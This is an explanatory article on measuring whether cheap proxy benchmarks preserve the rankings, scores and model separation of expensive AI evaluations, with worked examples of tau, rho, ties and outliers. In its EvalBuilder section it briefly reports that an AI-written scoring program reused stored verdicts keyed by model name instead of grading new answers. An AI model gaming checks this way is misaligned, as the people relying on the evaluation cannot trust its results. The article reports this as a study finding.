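# Measuring whether a cheaper benchmark preserves the conclusions of an expensive evaluation

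## What is a proxy benchmark, and what would it mean for it to preserve a conclusion?

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, customers and outside evaluators run benchmarks to learn how good a model is, or which of several models is best. When a full run costs too much, they can substitute something cheaper, such as a tenth of the items or a statistical estimate from other tests. The cheaper evaluation is called the proxy, and the expensive one is called the reference. Fidelity is the degree to which people would draw the same conclusions from the proxy as from the reference. A proxy may preserve some kinds of conclusions but not others.

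### What a full evaluation costs

Much of the expense today comes from agent benchmarks, in which a model works through each task over many steps, running commands, reading files or searching the web. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost per item for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for the model to fix, was $1.19 per item, or about $595 for a full pass. For GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant with tools, it was $0.38 per item, or about $63 in all. For the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it was $0.006 per question, about 1/200 of the cost of a software issue.

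Other models and set-ups can cost far more. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, took the costs of three frontier models from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass cost $715 to $935 on SWE-bench Verified, $122 to $1,305 on GAIA's 165 tasks, and $641 to $2,270 on SWE-bench Multimodal. Benchmarks that require research work cost even more. One evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, cite single runs that cost tens of thousands of dollars, with half a day or a full day of agent work per task.

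Few users run an evaluation only once. Shi and colleagues point out that a team tuning an agent may repeat it dozens of times in a development cycle. At $760 per run, thirty runs cost $22,800. Repeating runs to average out chance multiplies the cost again. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, running nine models on nine benchmarks once each cost about $40,000. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost $320,000.

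### The score matrix

The results of a benchmark fit in a table with one row per model and one column per item. The entry x(m, i) is the score of model m on item i: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, or a fraction where the item allows partial credit or the model makes several attempts. A model's score on the whole benchmark is the mean of its row:

r(m) = [x(m, 1) + x(m, 2) + … + x(m, N)] / N

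Here is such a matrix for four invented models and ten items.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

For agents, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) treats the same model in two scaffolds as two agents because the scaffold changes the results.

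Some benchmarks do not use the row mean. HELM, a broad suite from Stanford, ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, averaged over the suite's scenarios. A model's win rate therefore depends on which other models are in the table. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that removing a low-ranked model can change which model leads.

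Real matrices also have missing scores, which matters because most ways of building a proxy learn from a filled matrix. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with one column per benchmark, and filled only 23.3% of the cells. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined a community store of item-level results in which 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

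### Three kinds of proxy

The most familiar proxy is a subset of the reference's own items, scored in the usual way. The saving comes entirely from the items left out, since each remaining item costs what it did before. (Shi and colleagues attack that remaining cost: they keep every item but halt an agent's run once a classifier is confident how it will end.)

A proxy can also predict a new model's reference score from its results on other benchmarks, without running the model on the reference. Song and colleagues pick about a hundred items from 19 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, coding and instruction following, then fit a formula that turns a model's answers into an estimated score on SWE-bench Verified or GAIA. Most items cost about a cent to run, so the whole set costs about a dollar. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use scores on whole benchmarks, predicting a model's missing scores from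 the few it already has.

The third kind of proxy consists of newly written tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, an AI agent receives some models' reference scores and transcripts of their work, and has 16 hours to write a set of tasks and a program that grades the answers. The resulting benchmark need not share any items, or even a format, with the reference.

These kinds of proxy require different evidence before we can trust them. For a random subset, sampling theory gives the likely error before any models are compared. That theory doesn't cover a prediction formula or a set of new tasks, so we have to compare its results with those of the reference evaluation on actual models.

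Source models are those whose reference results were used to build the proxy, and held-out models are those that played no part in building it. (Zhu and colleagues call the source models "visible", and several other papers call the held-out ones "target" models.) Agreement on source models is weak evidence, because fitting the proxy to those models' results can produce it. For example, Song and colleagues had 14 models in all, and a linear formula with 100 unconstrained weights, one per item, can almost always reproduce 14 scores exactly, whatever the items measure.

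### How the common subset methods work

Random sampling draws n of the N items with equal probability and reports the average score on them. If the benchmark has subtasks, stratified sampling draws the same number of items from each, so every subject is included. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) use both methods as baselines in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* Neither method needs source models. For a model that gets 70% of a very large benchmark right, a simple random sample of 100 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Part of this error is common to all models, because an unusually hard sample lowers every score. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) shows that if there are many models and the item scores of any two have correlation ρ, this common shift is about √ρ times the error of a single score, or 71% of it when ρ = 0.5. The shift changes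 the scores without changing the models' order, which helps explain why random subsets often rank models well, although an unlucky sample can still rank them badly.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random draw with clustering. For each pair of items in a classification task, the researchers measured how strongly the probabilities that the source models assign to the correct answers correlate. If the same models are confident on both items, running both is largely redundant. A clustering algorithm then picks n items, called anchor points, to minimise the sum of (1 − correlation) between each item and its closest anchor. Each anchor's weight is its cluster's share of the items, so an anchor that represents 200 of 1,000 items gets a weight of 0.2. Between 1 and 30 anchors ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt better than random items did. The method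 assumes that the correlations found in the source models also hold in new ones, and Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes fails.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, brought in item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. It gives the probability that model l answers item i correctly as

p(i, l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₗ + βᵢ))

where θₗ is the model's ability (a list of several numbers, in practice), αᵢ says how strongly the item draws on each ability, and a larger βᵢ makes the item harder. With a single ability, α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success and a model with θ = 0 a 38% chance. The source models' answers supply α and β for every item. Clustering the items on these values yields the subset. A new model answers the subset, its answers give an estimate of θ, and the formula fills in its probable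 score on each item it never saw. The final estimate blends this filled-in average with a cluster-weighted one like that of Anchor Points. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated accuracy on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them with an average error of about 2 points. Over 99% of the items in the filled-in average are then predictions, and the estimate is only as good as the fitted curve.

Regression drops the theory of ability and learns directly how subset answers relate to full scores. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe every method of this family as two separate choices: which items to run, and which function turns the answers into a predicted score. For the function they use ridge regression, which finds the constant w₀ and the item weights w that minimise

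Σ [r(m) − w₀ − w·x(m)]² + λ‖w‖²

over the source models m, where x(m) holds a model's answers on the subset. The second term penalises large weights and so restrains the overfitting that comes with many items and few models. A variant, kernel ridge regression, also takes account of pairs of items, since getting two particular questions right together may signal more than the sum of each alone. The items themselves can come from any selection method. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* uses a plain random sample followed by regression as its baseline.

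All of these methods except plain sampling require model calls in advance. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) gives the total number of calls needed to score m new models as km + ℓN, where k is the size of the subset, ℓ is the number of advance calls per item, and N is the number of items in the full benchmark. With the 319 source models used in *tinyBenchmarks*, a 100-item subset of a 14,000-item benchmark needs about 4.5 million calls in advance and saves 13,900 on each new model, so it reduces the total only from the 322nd new model onward. In practice, public leaderboards have often already supplied the source results. Far fewer results are available for agents, and the seven benchmarks that Ndzomga took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had between 13 and 38 agents each. *Scales++* avoids source models by having a language model rate each item on 16 mental demands, such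 as logical reasoning, and clustering the items by their ratings. At one call per rating, this reduces the total from the 17th new model onward.

### Which conclusion has to survive

People use the same benchmark scores to draw different conclusions. Someone tracking a model through training needs its score, while someone choosing between two versions needs only their order. Song and colleagues accordingly treat predicting a score and predicting the winner of a pair as separate goals, with a separate formula for each. A leaderboard ranks all the models. A buyer who will deploy one model cares about which is best and very little about the order of the lower-ranked ones. An acceptance rule, such as "the model must solve more than half of the tasks", depends only on whether the score is above the threshold.

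Some of these conclusions imply others. A correct ranking gives the order of every pair and identifies the best model, but it doesn't determine the scores, so it can't establish whether a model passes a threshold. Sufficiently accurate scores can support both kinds of conclusion. If every proxy score is within e points of the reference score, then two models more than 2e points apart keep their order, and a model more than e points from a threshold stays on the correct side. With e = 4, for example, the order can change only for models within 8 points of each other. Papers mostly report the average error, which is a weaker guarantee because the error for a single model can be much larger.

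The ten-item matrix above shows how these can differ. Suppose two people each cut it to five items. One keeps items 6 to 10, and the other keeps items 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (all ten items) | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Items 6–10 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Items 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Items 6 to 10 reproduce the reference ranking exactly, but their scores are off by 27.5 points on average, and model B, which passes the "more than half" rule on the reference, fails it on these items. The other subset's scores are off by 12.5 points on average and give the correct pass-or-fail verdict in all four cases, but they put B ahead of A, so the wrong model comes out best. Both subsets cost half as much as the reference. Which one has higher fidelity depends on what the result will be used for.

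The same split appears in real data. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly redrew HELM's examples at random and checked three conclusions each time. The models' scores and the full ranking were reliable, but the identity of the top model was not, even with as many examples as HELM normally uses. They concluded that discussing HELM's top model was pointless. A proxy that closely tracks HELM's overall ranking would therefore give little assurance to a user who wants to know which model is best.

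## Can a proxy pass one check and fail the others?

Yes. EvalBuilder (Zhu et al., October 2026) applied the same checks to ten proxies built by AI agents. For one of the two references, a different proxy ranked best on each of four measures.

### The checks in words

The first check is whether the proxy ranks the models in the same order as the reference. Zhu and colleagues measure this with pairwise accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that both evaluations put in the same order. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

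Another check compares the score values, mainly using the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's proxy score and its reference score. The average signed difference, called bias, shows whether the proxy scores are too high or too low overall.

Separation is how far apart the models' scores are on the proxy. The spread ratio measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the models' proxy scores by that of their reference scores. At a ratio of 0.2, the typical difference between models is a fifth as large on the proxy as on the reference.

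The two remaining checks repeat these measurements under harder conditions. One uses held-out models, and the other uses new responses collected after the proxy is final.

A proxy can preserve the ranking, score values or separation between models without preserving all three. In an invented example, four models score between 76% and 82% on a reference, and each of three proxies fails at least one of these checks.

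| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Mean absolute error | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 82 | 80 | 78 | 76 | | | |
| Proxy 1 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 6 of 6 | 30 points | 1.0 |
| Proxy 2 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 0 of 6 | 4 points | 1.0 |
| Proxy 3 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 6 of 6 | 1.8 points | 0.1 |

Proxy 1 ranks the models perfectly, but on its scores all four would fail a 70% acceptance rule that they pass on the expensive evaluation. Proxy 2 has a small error and exactly the right spread, but it ranks the models in reverse order. Proxy 3 does well on order and on score values, but only 0.2 points separate neighbouring models, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

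### How EvalBuilder worked

The two references were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. The builders were agents running on GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and each built one proxy per reference.

Each builder had to use the scores and transcripts of seven source models to produce about 50 new tasks, without copying the old ones, and a scoring program that gives each answer a value from 0 to 1. It could test the seven models on its draft tasks, score their answers and run a supplied script to measure ranking agreement, bias and spread. After each round it could revise the proxy, for instance by replacing a task that every model solved. Most builders submitted before the 16-hour limit, the fastest after about four and a half hours. The final proxies had 40 to 65 tasks.

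The held-out models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. After a builder submitted its proxy, Zhu and colleagues reran all ten models on the final tasks and computed every reported score from the new responses. New responses matter because a builder can fit its scoring program to the saved ones. One proxy ordered 90% of the source-model pairs correctly on saved responses but 55% on new ones.

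Building and testing were not perfectly separated. In one GPT-5.4 session, requests meant for the source model Kimi-K2.5 went to Kimi-K2.6, so the builder had already seen answers from a model that was supposed to be held out. The scoring program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for SWE-bench Verified also stored some earlier verdicts by task and model name, so it could apply an old verdict to a new answer.

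### Which proxy did best depends on the check

These are the results for all ten models together, with errors and bias in percentage points.

| Builder | Tasks | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Bias | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal-Bench 2.1* | | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 49% | 0.042 | 27.7 | +27.7 | 0.263 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 62% | 0.297 | 15.3 | +13.4 | 0.877 |
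| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 44% | −0.176 | 33.6 | +33.6 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 47% | −0.055 | 15.8 | +15.8 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 69% | 0.467 | 20.7 | −20.7 | 0.641 |
| *SWE-bench Verified* | | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 57% | 0.190 | 8.2 | −6.0 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 40% | −0.193 | 18.7 | −17.3 | 3.906 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50 | 43% | 0.137 | 3.0 | +1.8 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 62% | 0.288 | 7.9 | +7.9 | 0.202 |
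| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 60% | 0.588 | 22.2 | +22.2 | 0.265 |

Random guessing would order about 50% of pairs correctly, so none of these proxies is a good substitute for its reference. They fail in different ways, though. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's proxy ordered the most pairs correctly, Claude Opus 4.7's had the highest rank correlation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's had the smallest error, and GLM-5.2's had the best spread ratio.

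The most striking case is DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy, whose scores were off by only 3.0 points on average (0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet it ordered just 43% of the pairs correctly. This is probably because the models' reference scores were close together. Zhu and colleagues do not publish those scores, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard, has results for all ten models in the same scaffold, if its "DeepSeek V4" entry is the Pro version. The leaderboard scores range from 70.0% to 82.8%, with a mean of 78.0%. On these scores, guessing 78% for every model would be off by 3.0 points on average, the same as the best of the five proxies, but would not rank the models at all.

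An average error therefore means little unless we know how far apart the models' scores are. Song and colleagues report that their own proxies have an average error under 4 points, a rank correlation above 0.80 and about 85% of model pairs in the right order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy, tested on a different group of models, had a similar average error but put only about half that share of pairs in the right order.

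The spread ratio can mislead just as badly. GLM-5.2's proxy had a ratio of 0.985, almost exactly right, but ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly. The ratio depends only on how widely the scores are scattered, so it would stay the same if the models swapped scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proxy was more dangerous. It spread the models almost four times as widely as SWE-bench Verified does, but its rank correlation was negative, so someone who saw only its scores would find large, convincing differences that were mostly in the wrong direction.

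Any measure of separation that leaves out the reference has the same weakness. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of benchmark quality, defines a discriminability score that rises with the relative spread of the models' scores and with the share of pairs more than two points apart. This score can detect benchmarks on which all models look alike, as intended, but a benchmark that ranked the models in the reverse of the reference order could still get a high score.

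Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench proxy had the highest rank correlation of all ten, 0.588, and the largest error of the five SWE-bench proxies, 22.2 points. The bias is also +22.2, which means that no model scored below its reference score. If the reference scores were close to those of Vals AI, the models got nearly full marks, and that left little room for differences between them. (Its ranking result also deserves some caution, since this is the proxy with the stored verdicts.)

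Six of the ten proxies had a spread ratio below 0.5. One cause is tasks on which all models get the same score, because these add nothing to the differences between models. In Claude Opus 4.7's first draft for SWE-bench Verified, every source model got full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5.4's set for Terminal-Bench included a task to write a function that merges overlapping intervals. Its scoring program had no rule for that task and gave any non-empty answer 0.1, so all ten models got 0.1.

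The study reports only one run for each builder and reference, without error bars, so its results can't establish which model builds the best proxies. Small differences also mean little with only ten models. For example, the gap between 57% and 62% on SWE-bench Verified is two pairs out of 42. The time savings are uncertain too, because Zhu and colleagues estimated them rather than measuring them directly.

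### The same split in other studies

Larger studies show that ranking accuracy and score accuracy can differ outside EvalBuilder too, even for good proxies. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) compares random subsets of questions with subsets of the same size chosen so that no two questions are close in meaning. On Omni-MATH, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems, both approaches kept 332 problems and ranked 66 models almost exactly as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.996. But the chosen subset's scores were off by 4.8 points on average, against 1.6 for the random ones, a difference that the rank correlation alone would not have revealed. Kjorvezir and colleagues explain that removing similar questions changes the mix of topics and difficulty, which can move all the models'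 scores in the same direction and leave their order largely intact.

Ndzomga found a similar split between ranking agents and predicting their scores, using R² to measure how well a subset predicts scores. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average score for every agent. In tests that left out one agent at a time, the best selection method for each benchmark averaged a rank correlation of 0.95 and an R² of 0.90. When the tests left out every agent that used a particular scaffold, the rank correlation fell only to 0.92, but R² fell to 0.65. For Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, R² was negative while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The averages are somewhat inflated because the best methods were chosen after the results were known, but that choice raises both measures.

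Repairing a benchmark can change scores much more than ranks. Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of EvalBuilder's references, is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), 28 of the 89 tasks needed fixing because of outdated external software, too little computing power or instructions that did not match the tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared the two versions on 19 agents. Scores rose by up to 12 points, while the rank correlation between the versions was 0.958. The old version could therefore replace the new one for comparing most agents, but it could badly underestimate how many tasks a given agent can solve.

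### Why an average of the checks hides failures

Combining several checks that disagree into one number can be misleading, as the SWE-bench Verified results show. Suppose we average three quantities that each equal 1 for a perfect proxy: the pairwise accuracy, 1 minus the mean absolute error (expressed as a fraction), and 1 minus the distance of the spread ratio from 1, with a minimum of 0.

| Builder | Pairwise accuracy | 1 − error | Spread term | Average |
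|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.571 | 0.918 | 0.985 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.429 | 0.970 | 0.428 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.619 | 0.921 | 0.202 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.778 | 0.265 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.405 | 0.813 | 0 | 0.41 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy comes second in the average, ahead of the two that ordered the most pairs correctly, even though it did worse than coin flips at ordering models. Different weights would change the ranking, but any average lets a good result on one check make up for a bad result on another, which often isn't true for a user. A team that wants to know which of two models is better gains nothing from accurate scores if the order is wrong.

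EvalBuilder itself used a combined number during construction, to decide when a builder had stopped making progress:

s = ρ − 0.25 × min(1, |spread ratio − 1|)

where ρ is the rank correlation on the source models. By default, a session ended after three rounds in a row in which s failed to improve by more than 0.01. A proxy with ρ = 0.60 and a spread ratio of 0.2 gets s = 0.40, and so does one with ρ = 0.40 and a perfect spread ratio, although the first has the better ranking and the second the better separation. The formula also leaves out score error entirely, so a round that did nothing but remove a 20-point bias would count as no progress. And because the penalty stops growing at a ratio of 2, neither would a round that only brought the ratio down from 3.9 to 2. Zhu and colleagues used the formula only as a stopping rule and kept the measures separate in their final results.

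Averaging can also hide failures within a single check. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, selected questions from 35 benchmarks in five areas: tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. They point out that errors in different areas can cancel in the overall score. Suppose a model gets 60% in both coding and mathematics on the full benchmarks, but 50% in coding and 70% in mathematics on the subset. Its average is still 60%, although both area scores are off by 10 points. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculate the absolute error in each area and average those errors. Without this second figure, a developer using the subset to decide what to improve could focus on coding when the model is just as weak in mathematics.

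## How is agreement between two rankings measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Ranking agreement alone has several measures, and different proxies can score best on different measures, as happened with pairwise accuracy and rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified in EvalBuilder. The measures weigh mistakes differently. Some choices, such as which models to include, can raise the scores on all of them without improving the proxy.

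### Three measures on one example

Suppose six invented models take an expensive reference test and a 50-item proxy.

| Model | Reference score | Proxy score | Reference rank | Proxy rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 66 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 64 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 61 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 54 | 38 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
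| F | 40 | 42 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Six models form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The proxy reverses three of them (A–C, B–C and E–F) and keeps the other twelve in order. If S is the number of pairs in the same order and R the number of reversed pairs, then

pairwise accuracy = S / (S + R) = 12/15 = 80%

Kendall's tau = (S − R) / (S + R) = 9/15 = 0.60

Without ties, every pair is either in the same order or reversed. The reversed share is then 1 − accuracy, and tau is the difference between the two shares:

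tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

Tau and pairwise accuracy carry the same information on different scales. Coin flips get half the pairs right on average, which gives a tau of 0. A tau of 0.8 still leaves one pair in ten reversed, or 19 of the 190 pairs among 20 models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) point out this relationship in *Signal and Noise* for decision accuracy, their term for pairwise accuracy when small models serve as the proxy for large ones. They train small models on 25 datasets and check whether the order of the small models predicts the order of large models trained on the same data.

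Spearman's rho looks at how far each model has moved. For n models without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose one proxy swaps A with B, C with D and E with F, while another moves D from fourth place to first and leaves the rest in order. Both reverse three pairs and have a tau of 0.60, but rho is 0.83 for the first proxy and 0.66 for the second. The share of reversed pairs therefore can't be calculated from rho.

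Rho is also usually larger than tau. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying et al., 2025) compared subsets of benchmarks with the full versions on 17 models. For random sets of 100 MMLU questions, the average rho was 0.957 and the average tau was 0.858. Both were calculated from the same rankings, in which about 7% of the pairs were reversed. A paper that reports rho will therefore tend to look better than one that reports tau, even if their proxies are equally good.

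### Ties change the result

A proxy with few items has few possible scores, so models often tie. Two models with long-run accuracies of 70% and 75% tie on about 19% of ten-item tests and about 5% of hundred-item tests, if their answers are independent.

Suppose the six models above take a five-item proxy. A, B and C each solve four items, D and E each solve three, and F solves two. Four pairs are tied (A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E), and the other eleven are in the right order. Five common measures of agreement give four different values for this result.

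| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ties count as errors | 11/15 | 73% |
| Accuracy, ties count as half right | 13/15 | 87% |
| Accuracy, ties left out | 11/11 | 100% |
| tau-a | (11 − 0)/15 | 0.73 |
| tau-b | (11 − 0)/√(11 × 15) | 0.86 |

Tau-a divides S − R by the number of all pairs, tied or not. Tau-b divides it by √[(S + R + T₁)(S + R + T₂)], where T₁ is the number of pairs tied only on the reference and T₂ the number tied only on the proxy. According to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024), statisticians designed tau-a for comparing a ranking with a reference. It equals the average tau from breaking the ties at random. Tau-b is for two rankings of equal standing, and it corrects for the information that ties remove. We compare a proxy with a reference, so tau-a is the natural choice. When accuracy counts ties as half right,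 tau-a is twice the accuracy minus one (here, 2 × 0.87 − 1 ≈ 0.73). This conversion fails if we count ties as errors.

Zhu and colleagues count proxy ties as errors in EvalBuilder. They leave out pairs that tie on the reference, which have no correct order, so SWE-bench Verified has 42 usable pairs instead of the 45 that ten models form. Claude Opus 4.7's proxy for SWE-bench Verified gave all three held-out models the same score, so it got 0 out of 3 on the pairs among them. Half credit for ties would have made that 1.5 out of 3, the same as guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy did worse than chance on pairwise accuracy but had a slightly positive rho. Counting ties as errors can produce this kind of disagreement, and so can rho's heavier penalty for large displacements.

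None of these conventions gives a proxy credit for finding that two models are equally good. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines this problem in machine translation, where cheap automatic metrics are tested against human ratings. In its example, human raters give four of six translations the same score. One metric reproduces that tie but swaps the other two translations, so it is wrong on 1 pair of 15. A second metric gives all six translations different scores, so it is wrong on the six tied pairs. Tau-a is still higher for the second metric (0.60, against 0.47 for the first), and tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second). The paper recommends a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties, which is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. This measure suits users who want a proxy to preserve findings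 of "no difference".

Ties can also inflate an average correlation by removing a proxy's failures from it. If a proxy gives every model the same score, tau-b, rho and Pearson's correlation all require division by zero, and software may leave the undefined value out of an average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few levels and found that its average tau-b rose by a large margin, because many groups of translations had dropped out of the calculation. The average for a proxy tested separately on several groups of models could rise in the same way, so a report should give the number of tied pairs and undefined cases along with the average.

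### Adding weak models raises every coefficient

Suppose four strong models, A, B, C and D, score 80, 79, 78 and 77 on the reference, and a proxy ranks them B, D, A, C. The proxy orders three of the six pairs correctly, the number expected by chance. Suppose the comparison also includes six much weaker models, with reference scores between 10 and 60, and the proxy places all six correctly.

| | Pairwise accuracy | tau | rho |
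|---|---|---|---|
| Four strong models | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All ten models | 93% | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The proxy is still useless for choosing among the strong models. The coefficients are high because of 39 additional pairs, nearly all of which match models so unequal that almost any test would rank them correctly.

This pattern appears in real data from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers also need proxies because a full evaluation requires people to judge a great many documents. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, looked at the search systems in TREC 8, one round of an annual comparison. A smaller evaluation, which used judgments of only the top document that each system returned for each query, had a tau of 0.733 with the full evaluation. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among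 the ten best, so the smaller evaluation put most pairs of leading systems in the wrong order. Judging the top six documents raised the overall tau to 0.898, but tau among the ten best rose only to 0.156.

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the coefficient for only the models that a user would seriously consider, but the result can change sharply when there are very few of them. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined metrics for German–English translation, including BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the data could not show whether metrics get worse for strong systems. A poor coefficient among four leading models therefore suggests that the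 proxy may fail there, but doesn't prove it.

Rank coefficients also treat the reversal of two nearly equal models like any other reversal. Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, criticise these coefficients for ignoring whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant. Restricting the comparison to strong models worsens this problem, because a larger share of the remaining pairs are close.

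### One extreme model can carry a Pearson correlation

Some papers report Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks. If x is a model's reference score, y its proxy score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson correlation is 1 when the models' proxy scores, plotted against their reference scores, lie exactly on a rising straight line. Each model's contribution grows with its distance from the average, so a single outlier can determine the result. Suppose four models score 71, 72, 73 and 74 on the reference and 72, 74, 71 and 73 on the proxy, and a fifth scores 20 on both. The correlation is 0 for the first four models and 0.998 for all five.

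| | Pearson | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the fifth | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The fifth model raises all three measures, but only Pearson's correlation becomes almost perfect.

Mathur and colleagues found the same effect in the 2019 competition for English–German translation, which had 22 systems, two of them outliers. With all systems included, the automatic metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Without the outliers, the correlation was −0.01, so the metric gave no usable information about the other 20 systems. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The outliers also hid the differences between good and mediocre metrics. The correlation for ESIM, the best metric, was only 0.02 higher than BLEU's with all systems included, but 0.12 higher without the outliers.

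To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues start from the median reference score and calculate

MAD = 1.483 × median(|x − median(x)|)

They exclude any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. An extreme value barely changes the median and the MAD, but it pulls the mean towards it and increases the standard deviation. In the example above, the median reference score is 72 and the MAD is 1.483. The fifth model is 35 MADs from the median, and the others are all within 1.4.

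The rule uses only reference scores because excluding models for odd proxy scores would remove the proxy's own errors. Excluding an outlier under this rule can still hide such an error. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very bad system a very high score, and leaving that system out changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Reporting the correlation with and without the outlier avoids this problem.

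A simpler check, which works for any coefficient, is to recalculate it with each model left out in turn. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes in companies, compares 12 models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on 33 real changes. Rho was 0.92 with all the models and never fell below 0.90 when one was left out, so no single model was responsible for the agreement.

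### Errors at the top count for more

Tau and rho give an error at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate this with two methods of ranking eight systems. One scrambles the true top four and the other scrambles the true bottom four, each reversing five of the 28 pairs. Tau is 0.64 for both, although only the second method identifies the best system.

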